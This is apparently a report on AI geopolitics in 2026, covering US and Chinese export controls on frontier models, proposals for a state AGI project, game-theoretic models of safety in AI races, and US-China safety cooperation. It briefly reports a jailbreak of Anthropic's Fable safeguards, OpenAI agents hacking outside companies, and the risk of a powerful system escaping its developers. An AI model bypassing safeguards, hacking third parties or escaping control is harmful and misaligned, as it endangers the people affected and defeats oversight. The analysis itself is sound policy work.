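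Chinese screening has mostly aimed to keep people and companies in. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on unnamed sources. Officials also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export law. In June the government tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology or data. According to a headline in the same newspaper, China has extended travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms.

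### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable to the public three days earlier, with safeguards against requests for help with hacking or dangerous biology. It offered Mythos, which lacks some of those safeguards, only to vetted organisations.

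Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government's letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), citing CNN, identifies Amazon as the company that found the jailbreak. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak had turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same kind of flaw without a jailbreak.

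Two weeks later the Commerce Department let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks. The company had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for later models. Neither side said what technical changes it had made.

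It is unclear how much the order was about safety. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, so nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The order makes more sense as an attempt to keep the model from foreign governments, and The Straits Times reports that the administration feared misuse by military intelligence in China and Russia. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by moving to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

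Even a short ban gave foreign customers a reason to want their own suppliers. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, raised the issue of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). American companies looked elsewhere too. AI Central's newsletter article *Tug-of-War* describes their use of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese models' share of that use rose from about 11 percent before February to more than 30 percent, with a peak of 46 percent. The newsletter gives no source for these figures. Chinese models were also 60 to 90 percent cheaper, so the ban can explain only part of the rise. The clearest case of a company switching is the start-up Lindy, which moved all its traffic to DeepSeek during the ban.

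The order also gave Washington influence over other companies. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 later that month, the government asked it to begin with a small group of partners that the administration had approved. OpenAI complied, but said this "should not become the long-term default".

### China's draft controls on its own models

By the time of the American order, Beijing was considering limits of its own. In June and early July 2026, its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss keeping the most advanced Chinese models from foreigners. Officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law. Two of the sources quoted by The Straits Times said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos to attack Chinese software. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity firm 360, said publicly that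 China needed its own Mythos. This looks like a security dilemma, set off by a working American model much more than by talk of a race.

On 16 October two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. It would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters.

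News reports differ on which models China's draft AI export controls would cover. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. These models must also have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or rank among the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the important data and the thresholds separately, and adds a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations in training. On that reading, the controls would cover more models.

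The draft has large exemptions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and developers could still connect their own software to them. The controls would not cover technology that is already public. The commerce ministry has also promised automatic licences for open-source development, joint research and Chinese data centres abroad, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The effect of the rules therefore depends on how freely officials grant licences for the weights of future leading models.

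One part of the policy took effect at once, and since 16 October exporters have had to register any transfer of the 40 technologies in advance. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the list, and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

The ministry describes the revision as routine and says it is not aimed at any country. It justifies the AI controls by saying that criminals or hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack defence systems and critical infrastructure. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors sees "more than routine maintenance" because the draft covers fields in which China has a growing edge. ChinaTalk observes that in recent years the list has mostly covered technologies that give China leverage over other countries.

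If Beijing applies the controls strictly, Chinese companies will have to sell access to their best models and keep the weights to themselves, much as American companies do. That could make AI safer. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to undo, and a few chips would be enough to run one. But independent researchers would have fewer strong models whose internals they could study.

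### State direction of research

The American and Chinese governments also influence what AI researchers work on. In the United States, several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing power to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to scientific research, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). That is less than a fifth of what Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. China's plans for spreading AI cover more of the economy, and in 2026 officials considered restricting who may fund AI start-ups, but the government has not pooled the country's chips.

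State direction need not speed up the AI race, and its effect on risk depends on the goals a government chooses. The Townhall column calls on the president to direct the Genesis Mission toward curing cancer and to have each leading developer use at least 75 percent of its computing power to serve users, which would leave much less for AI that builds its own successors. A government could just as easily use its influence to demand military systems sooner.

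### A single state project

In its 2024 report to Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The original Manhattan Project secretly built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. The comparison leaves out a great deal, including the fact that companies already sell AI to the public.

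Protection from theft is the main security argument for such a project. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A spy who copied a secret model of that size would get the trained model without paying to train it. A company that serves millions of customers has to keep its models on many servers and hire quickly. A government could confine the weights to a few guarded sites, vet everyone who worked there and use its intelligence services to look for spies. It could also stop American companies from racing one another, so that a pause for safety would not put a domestic competitor ahead.

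Even strict secrecy can fail. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. A single AI project would also put everything worth stealing in one place.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the beliefs that would justify a race to superintelligence also show why it would be so dangerous. If superintelligence would let one state dominate all others, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might use sabotage or force to stop it. A system powerful enough to defeat a major power might also escape its developers' control. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a government that accepts the premises of the race should want an agreement not to build superintelligence.

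The argument against a Manhattan Project for AI is convincing if a state expects superintelligence to be decisive. It is weaker if the state expects AI to bring only a moderate military advantage, but then the state also has much less reason to start such a project. The harder problem is whether a government could trust its rival to keep an agreement not to start one. If it could not, it might go ahead with its own project and accept the danger.

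Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought asked in 2024 whether there should be a single Western AGI project. They found the effects on security and on the race with China hard to predict. A single project might gain a longer lead, or it might frighten China into a much bigger effort. They were more confident that a single project would concentrate power, which was their main reason for opposing it.

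A state project would also have trouble hiring. American security rules would probably exclude many foreign researchers, and the June order showed that a leading company employs people whom such rules would exclude. Without foreign researchers, the project would move more slowly, and some of them might work for a rival instead.

A government could not easily hide the existence of a national AI project. The project would need tens of thousands of chips, and Barnett points out that few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if those researchers began to disappear into government service. Rivals would then know that the project existed but not how far it had progressed or how carefully it was run, and they might well assume the worst. If AI systems learn to do most AI research, a secret project will need fewer well-known researchers, and their disappearance will become a weaker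 warning sign.

### What secrecy does to review, mistakes and power

Outside review helps because different people notice different flaws. If each team of testers has a 30 percent chance of finding a certain flaw, two teams working independently would find it about half the time, and ten would find it 97 percent of the time. The true benefit is smaller because testers with similar training miss similar flaws.

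The Fable case shows why extra testers matter. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break the model's safeguards. Within days of the release, another company reported a way around them. The flaw may have been minor, as Anthropic claims, but earlier testing had not led Anthropic to fix it. As written, the June order shut out every foreign tester, including those in allied governments.

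Secrecy has some safety benefits, because attackers can't exploit a weakness they don't know about. A state project could also give security clearances to outside reviewers. Under the White House accord of September 2026, leading American developers agreed to embed third-party evaluators in their laboratories, and a secret project could do the same. But its evaluators could not publish what they found, so other developers would not learn from it and voters would not know if the government ignored it.

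Mistakes would also be harder to correct in a secret project. After OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI laboratories signed an open letter asking the industry to slow down, as Townhall reports. In a classified programme, employees who published such a warning could lose their clearances or go to prison. Bad policies also last longer in secret. Anthropic was able to publish the terms of the June order and dispute the reasons for it, and the government withdrew it in under three weeks. Private negotiations may have mattered more than the public argument, which could not have happened in a secret project.

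Concentration of power may be the most serious danger, because it would remain even if the project were technically safe. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon punished the company but could not simply order its researchers to do the work. In a single state project, nobody outside the government could refuse. A president who controlled the most capable AI could use it against domestic opponents as well as foreign ones, and courts and legislators can't easily restrain a programme they know little about.

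Leaving AI to companies also concentrates power. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that a technology this dangerous should not be in the hands of oligarchs. His argument is based on the need for public control and does not depend on a race with China. But it supports a project that answers to elected representatives, who would lose much of their control if the project were secret.

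Secrecy in one country also affects what others believe. Barnett argues that a state with no hidden AI programme would find this hard to prove, because it would have to let foreign inspectors into its military data centres. If it refused, as most states probably would, its rivals might start secret projects to guard against a programme that did not exist.

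## Why rivals may spend less on safety

Testing an AI system before release takes staff, computing power and time, so a developer that skips some of the tests can release sooner. A developer without rivals would gain little from releasing sooner, but one with a close rival has to weigh the chance of an accident against the chance of coming second. Economists and political scientists have modelled this choice mathematically. Their models help identify which features of a race make it dangerous, and forming blocs changes several of those features at once. The models can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because nobody can measure most of the quantities in them.

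### How the lead and enmity set the level of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and several later models build on it. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

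A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s. The other team then reasons as follows:

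1. To overtake the leader, it must choose a safety level below s − Δ.
2. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of just under s − Δ, so that is the most it can gain by overtaking.
3. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the team that lost.
4. Staying behind is therefore at least as good as overtaking if s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

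The leader can set its safety level at its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more care than that, the other team would reduce its own safety to overtake it.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

The last two rows have the same risk because the effects of doubling the lead and doubling enmity cancel out. The team that is behind never wins in any of these cases, but its willingness to cut corners still forces the leader to take risks.

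A lead of 0.2 is one that a team could close by lowering its safety level by 0.2. Nobody knows how many months of AI development that represents, so these percentages are not forecasts.

Racing can reduce safety even when nobody skips a test. *Against racing to AGI* points out that researchers use existing AI systems to work out how to make AI safe. If developers replace each generation of systems twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with it, so they know less about safety when the next one arrives. A developer could make up for the lost time by giving safety researchers more computing power, but in a race it would want that power for its next model.

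### How blocs change the race

When every team knows the others' capabilities, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are more likely to be close in capability. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result from a different kind of model, developed by the economists Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

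A bloc that merged its members' projects would therefore make the race safer if nothing else changed. But Pax Silica has not merged any projects. Several American companies are racing one another inside it, and members such as the UAE are building their own models, partly to avoid depending on Washington. For now, the United States would reduce the number of competitors much more by setting up a single state project than by recruiting more allies.

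Blocs probably also raise enmity between rivals. A country that trades with the winner of a race shares some of the winner's gains, and decoupling ends that sharing. JD Vance's warning that Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI implies an enmity close to 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging into joint projects. Members of a bloc may do all of this with each other but do the opposite with the rival bloc.

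These two effects can cancel out. With five teams and an enmity of 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent. If the five merge into two and enmity doubles to 1, the chance is still 67 percent.

Chip controls may lengthen the American side's lead, but in this model that reduces the risk of disaster only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. Suppose that controls lengthen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, while the anger they cause raises enmity from 0.25 to 0.5. The leader's safety then falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster doubles from 20 to 40 percent. The model also assumes that the leader would use its lead to improve safety, which an actual government might not do.

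### Why knowing more can be more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Such a team has no particular reason to think that cutting a few corners on safety would change the result. If it learns that a rival is almost level, both teams know that a small cut could decide the race.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams. With a wider range of capabilities, skill and resources matter more, so a team gains relatively less by skipping precautions.

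| Range of capabilities | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks. A weak team can win only if its rival is weak too, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely. When both teams know both capabilities, two strong teams with similar capabilities will also take risks. This is why openness is more dangerous than secrecy in the second row. In the third row, where enmity is lower, openness is safer.

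Governments and companies know a good deal about their own AI, so no bloc could leave them completely ignorant. Blocs and secret projects are more likely to turn a race in which each side knows both sides' capabilities into one in which each knows only its own. In the table, whether this change raises or lowers the chance of disaster depends on the level of enmity. If enmity also rises from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 42 percent (third row, last column) to 67 percent (first row, next-to-last column).

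In this model the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that assumption with a measure of how decisive small advantages are. If decisiveness is 6, a state that is ahead by 0.1 after accounting for its safety spending has a 65 percent chance of winning, compared with 99 percent if decisiveness is 50. Less decisive races are generally safer, because a state gains little by spending less on safety.

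Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was safer than secrecy when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. They expect high decisiveness when a technology refines an existing one and developers know how to turn resources into results. That seems to fit today's leading AI models better than it fits a future system that depends on an undiscovered method.

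Emery-Xu and colleagues also looked for these effects in the history of weapons and space programmes. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States hurried to build long-range missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. In this case secrecy produced an arms build-up that accurate information might have prevented. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear bombs between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race, because its rivals did not know how far behind they were. The researchers give only one case for each combination of secrecy and gap between rivals, so the cases illustrate the theory but do not test it.

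In the models described so far, each team chooses its safety level only once, so a team that finds a rival close behind cannot offer to slow down if the rival does too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep adjusting their speed while knowledge about safety improves at a steady rate. If either firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a common disaster, which becomes more likely the further ahead the AI gets. The firms can race or pace themselves, but pacing is harder to sustain when they can hide new capabilities for some time before releasing them.

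AI developers release new models every few months and watch their competitors, so a game with repeated choices describes their situation better than one with a single choice. This weakens the case for secrecy, because a state that can see its rival slow down has a reason to slow down too, though reliable evidence of restraint is hard to get.

### Laggards, and safety research that backfires

In the 2013 model, a longer lead is never worse. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a less reassuring result. It models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can use the technology immediately, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Each state would rather lose the race than see a disaster, but how strongly it prefers this depends on the enmity between them.

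A state that is behind usually waits if enmity is moderate or if it has little chance of winning. The race then becomes more dangerous if that state catches up. But if enmity is high and the state that is behind is still quite capable, it will gamble on a version of the technology it doesn't fully understand, and the danger falls when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace. A runner who is a little way back may see a short cut as the only chance, while runners who are level can win without cheating and those far behind have given up.

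On this account, export controls would be most dangerous if they kept a capable and hostile rival slightly behind. China may well be in that position, since its companies' models have stayed close to American ones despite the chip shortage. Tighter controls might set it back far enough that it gives up, but they would also increase hostility, and a sufficiently hostile state is slower to give up.

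Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely, because states may respond by taking more risks. In one of their numerical examples, enmity is 0.3 and each use of the most powerful version a state can build carries a risk of disaster. When that risk is above about 20 percent, neither state uses the most powerful version before one of them has mastered the technology. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the states use it only if they have drawn level. Below 17 percent, they use it whether they are ahead, behind or level. Research that lowered the risk of each use from 21 to 16 percent would therefore raise the chance that the race ended in disaster.

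Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements reduce the overall danger, and that point comes sooner when enmity is high. Two hostile states would be using the technology anyway, so making it safer does less to weaken their restraint. This is a fairly strong argument for safety research in a world already split into blocs.

### When a pause serves both sides

Many people who favour racing concede that it is dangerous but argue that a state that stopped alone would lose. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tested that argument for superintelligence in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, each of two states either races, which brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which brings none. Unlike in the earlier models, a catastrophe can be far worse than losing to the rival.

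C is how bad a state thinks a catastrophe would be, where 1 equals the value of winning safely. W is how much better winning is than losing, from 0 to 1. L is the chance that the state would lose if both sides did the same thing. B is the advantage a state gets from racing while the other pauses, equal to 0.15 divided by the uncertainty about who will win. The state's best choice then depends on two thresholds:

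- It pauses if its rival pauses when C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1.
- It pauses even if its rival races when C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1.

For two evenly matched states, L is 0.5 and the thresholds come out as follows.

| Assumptions | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, uncertainty 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
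| Winner takes all, uncertainty 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner takes 70 percent, uncertainty 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If they think it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those figures, both may race or both may pause, depending on trust. Katzke and Futerman's argument against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence fits this middle range, since they think both states would prefer restraint if they could count on each other.

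An uneven race can have a different outcome. Suppose the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both states raced, the winner takes all, and uncertainty is 0.1. When C is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the trailing state keeps racing. It then wins about a third of the time, so the overall chance of catastrophe is about 5 percent, compared with 15 percent if both had raced.

Someone who takes human extinction seriously would put C far above 8.9, which would make pausing in a state's own interest even if it acted alone. But the state must also believe that the danger is real. A president who thought the risk was close to zero would see no reason to stop. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent figure as a middle value between surveys of AI researchers. One survey found a median estimate of about 5 percent for extinction, while respondents to an older one put the chance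 of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent.

The model also makes pausing look easier than it is. In the model, a state that pauses can still win the race safely, and if both pause, one of them eventually gets superintelligence without any risk. These assumptions describe two careful developers better than they describe a real ban, under which neither side would win and each would have to trust the other not to start again.

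Roussel and colleagues list open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit in Britain and Biden's order on AI safety as evidence that leaders are coming to support a pause. They do not mention that Trump has since revoked that order. Their paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its writers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

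Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the general conclusion from a different starting point. Racing is the only stable outcome in the model when the disaster risk, the rate of progress on safety and the firms' regular earnings are all low, while pacing is the only stable outcome when all three are high. In between, either can last. High earnings favour caution because a disaster would end them, so two rich AI companies have more to lose from racing than two struggling ones.

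### What the models leave out

In every model described here, the main effect of taking more care is that a team falls behind or at least has to wait. But some safety work also makes a product better. Customers want AI that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data, and work toward either can make a system easier to control. Weak safeguards can also slow a company down, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026, when a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Fable. Rivals therefore have good reason to do this kind of safety work even in a close race. Competition threatens work without these benefits, such as looking for dangerous abilities that no customer would notice.

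The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, since American parties compete for power every few years and may put the next election ahead of the country's long-term interest. An election can also change how hostile a country is to its rivals. A rival deciding how much to trust a promise of restraint has to guess who will be in office when the promise matters, and companies may decide whether to show restraint before any government does.

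In each model, a disaster would hurt both rivals, but none of the models includes the many countries outside the race, which would also suffer and have no say in how much risk the rivals take. If the two blocs weigh only their own losses, they will accept more risk than the world as a whole would choose.

Most of the models also end when one side wins, although the loser of an AI race would probably keep building and testing. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which the loser can also cause a disaster. Each state's own caution then protects it less, because the other may be careless, so each takes less care. This can halve the level of safety that each chooses if both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 1 and neither state knows its capability. The result is especially relevant to blocs, which would deploy separate AI systems side by side for years.

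Armstrong et al. and Stafford et al. do not consider rivals so hostile that they would prefer a disaster to losing. Few leaders would say they felt that way about human extinction, but some might about a smaller catastrophe. In a race with such rivals, the lead would have to be even longer before anyone could risk being careful.

### Evidence from an experiment and a survey

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers play a simple version of one. In each round a player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen unsafe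 development, up to a maximum chance of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

The experiment confirmed neither of the researchers' main preregistered predictions. Players behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 players. The clearest was that players imitated their opponents. When an opponent had just chosen the unsafe option, a player's odds of choosing it next were roughly 80 to 90 percent higher, other things being equal.

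Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, which fits the idea of the frustrated laggard. This second pattern is fragile, since it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The researchers looked for the two patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm both.

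The game also differs from an AI race between states because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show whether people hold back when a disaster would hurt everyone. The players were individuals choosing for themselves, without advisers, intelligence reports or any chance to negotiate. The result on imitation seems the most likely to carry over, because governments also watch their rivals, and it suggests that one visible reckless act could spread.

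Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gathered many more opinions for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 AI experts from many countries using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and could change their answers. They rated the severity of 24 risks over the following five years, with each expert covering only the risks in their own field. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states rush to develop and use AI for advantage, making them more likely to release unsafe systems.

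Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of leading to catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. With practical and affordable measures, the figure fell to 7 percent, one of the largest drops for any risk. The experts evidently think governments and companies can reduce this risk, but the survey described the measures so briefly that respondents may have had very different ones in mind.

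The survey defined catastrophe broadly, to include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The financial threshold is far below what most people mean by a catastrophic risk. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments, which used a much stricter definition of about 800 million deaths, gave estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. They also warn that their own figures summarise expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. The 95 percent confidence interval of 12.0 to 21.6 percent reflects variation in the experts' answers, which could all be wrong in the same direction.

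The question's wording may also have raised the rating. It described competition as increasing the risk of unsafe releases, so an expert who doubted that link had no neutral way to say so. When the whole panel chose the three risks that worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, and competitive dynamics was not among the top five. Competition may do most of its damage by making other risks worse, in which case the experts could reasonably have named those instead. The survey also combined rivalry between companies with rivalry between states, so it does not estimate how much of the danger would remain if the United States and China stopped competing but their companies did not.

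## What separation does to cooperation on safety

Rival states can keep competing and still lower the risk of a catastrophe by sharing AI safety research, warnings when a system does something dangerous, testing methods, and ways to check that both sides are keeping to agreed limits. Separate supply chains, secrecy and distrust obstruct all four, though separation may make some of the checking easier. The United States and China announced several joint steps in the autumn of 2026, but few had become working arrangements by early December.

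### Safety research and the fear of leaks

Safety researchers study how to read a model's internal workings, catch it deceiving people, and keep it within the limits its users set. They publish much of this work, so a team in Beijing can read an American result on the day it appears. Repeating the experiment on a leading model is harder because it often requires access to weights that American companies keep secret. Code written for Nvidia's chips also needs reworking for Huawei's, so a split in hardware slows each side in checking the other's findings.

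Distrust also leads governments to put legal obstacles in the way of cooperation. The American order of June 2026 barred foreign safety researchers from Anthropic's newest models, and China now makes exporters register any transfer of the AI technologies on its draft control list. Even before these measures, joint research between the two countries was growing more slowly than expected from their output.

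The usual argument against sharing safety research is that it also helps rivals build more capable AI. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI pursue human goals, and it then helped turn language models into commercial products such as ChatGPT. Trump made a blunter version of the argument in September 2026, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" and putting the American lead at a year or more (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

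A made-up example shows when the worry is justified. Suppose the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning the race, and its AI would have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. The rival has a 30 percent chance of winning, and its AI would have a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. The leader could share research that cuts the rival's chance of causing a disaster to 30 percent.

| | Leader wins safely | Rival wins safely | Disaster |
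|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| Sharing, nothing leaks | 56% | 21% | 23% |
| Sharing, and the rival's chance of winning rises to 40% | 48% | 28% | 24% |

The leader in an AI race loses nothing by sharing safety research that reveals nothing about how to build more capable systems. If the research does reveal this, sharing it still reduces the danger but makes the leader less likely to win. With the payoffs that Armstrong and colleagues used, where a rival's success is worth 1 minus the leader's enmity toward it, the leader gains from sharing such research only if its enmity is below 0.2. Two hostile blocs would be well above that. The more a piece of safety research reveals about capability, the more its exchange depends on good relations.

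*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) replies that the risk depends on the area of research. It asks whether cooperation in an area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable even for rivals. Its questions give roughly these answers for the four things that states might share.

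| What rivals could share | Advances capability? | Exposes secrets? | Gives an opening for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on a leading model | Often | Yes, if it needs the weights | Yes, if it reveals weaknesses |
| Warnings of incidents | Rarely | Somewhat, by showing what a system can do | Somewhat, if attackers learn of an unrepaired flaw |
| Procedures for testing | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
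| The test questions themselves | Sometimes, for weapons and hacking | Yes | Yes, because a developer could train a model to pass |
| Tools for verification | Rarely | Depends on the design | Yes, if one side hides a flaw in the tool |

Rival governments have a particular reason to develop verification tools together, because neither would trust a monitoring device that the other had built alone. This is a good answer to people who oppose all cooperation because it helps the rival. It is a weaker argument for joint research on making the most advanced models safe, where the knowledge that would help most is also the most likely to leak.

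### Shared tests and the institutes that run them

Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, met in San Francisco in November 2024 to set up an international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes are public bodies that study advanced models and test them for dangerous abilities, and members have run joint tests to see whether their methods give the same results. China is not a member, and its researchers formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025.

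The network's membership resembles a bloc's, but Pax Silica cannot have caused China's absence from it. Six of Pax Silica's seven original signatories already belonged to the network a year before the coalition began.

The institutes have also moved closer to national security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June of that year, the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to assess adversaries' AI systems as well as American ones. That September, the center published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable than leading American ones and easier to hijack. Those findings may well be right, but a Chinese company has little reason to hand over a model for testing if the tester's government will use the results against it in the market. The institutes' international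 network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

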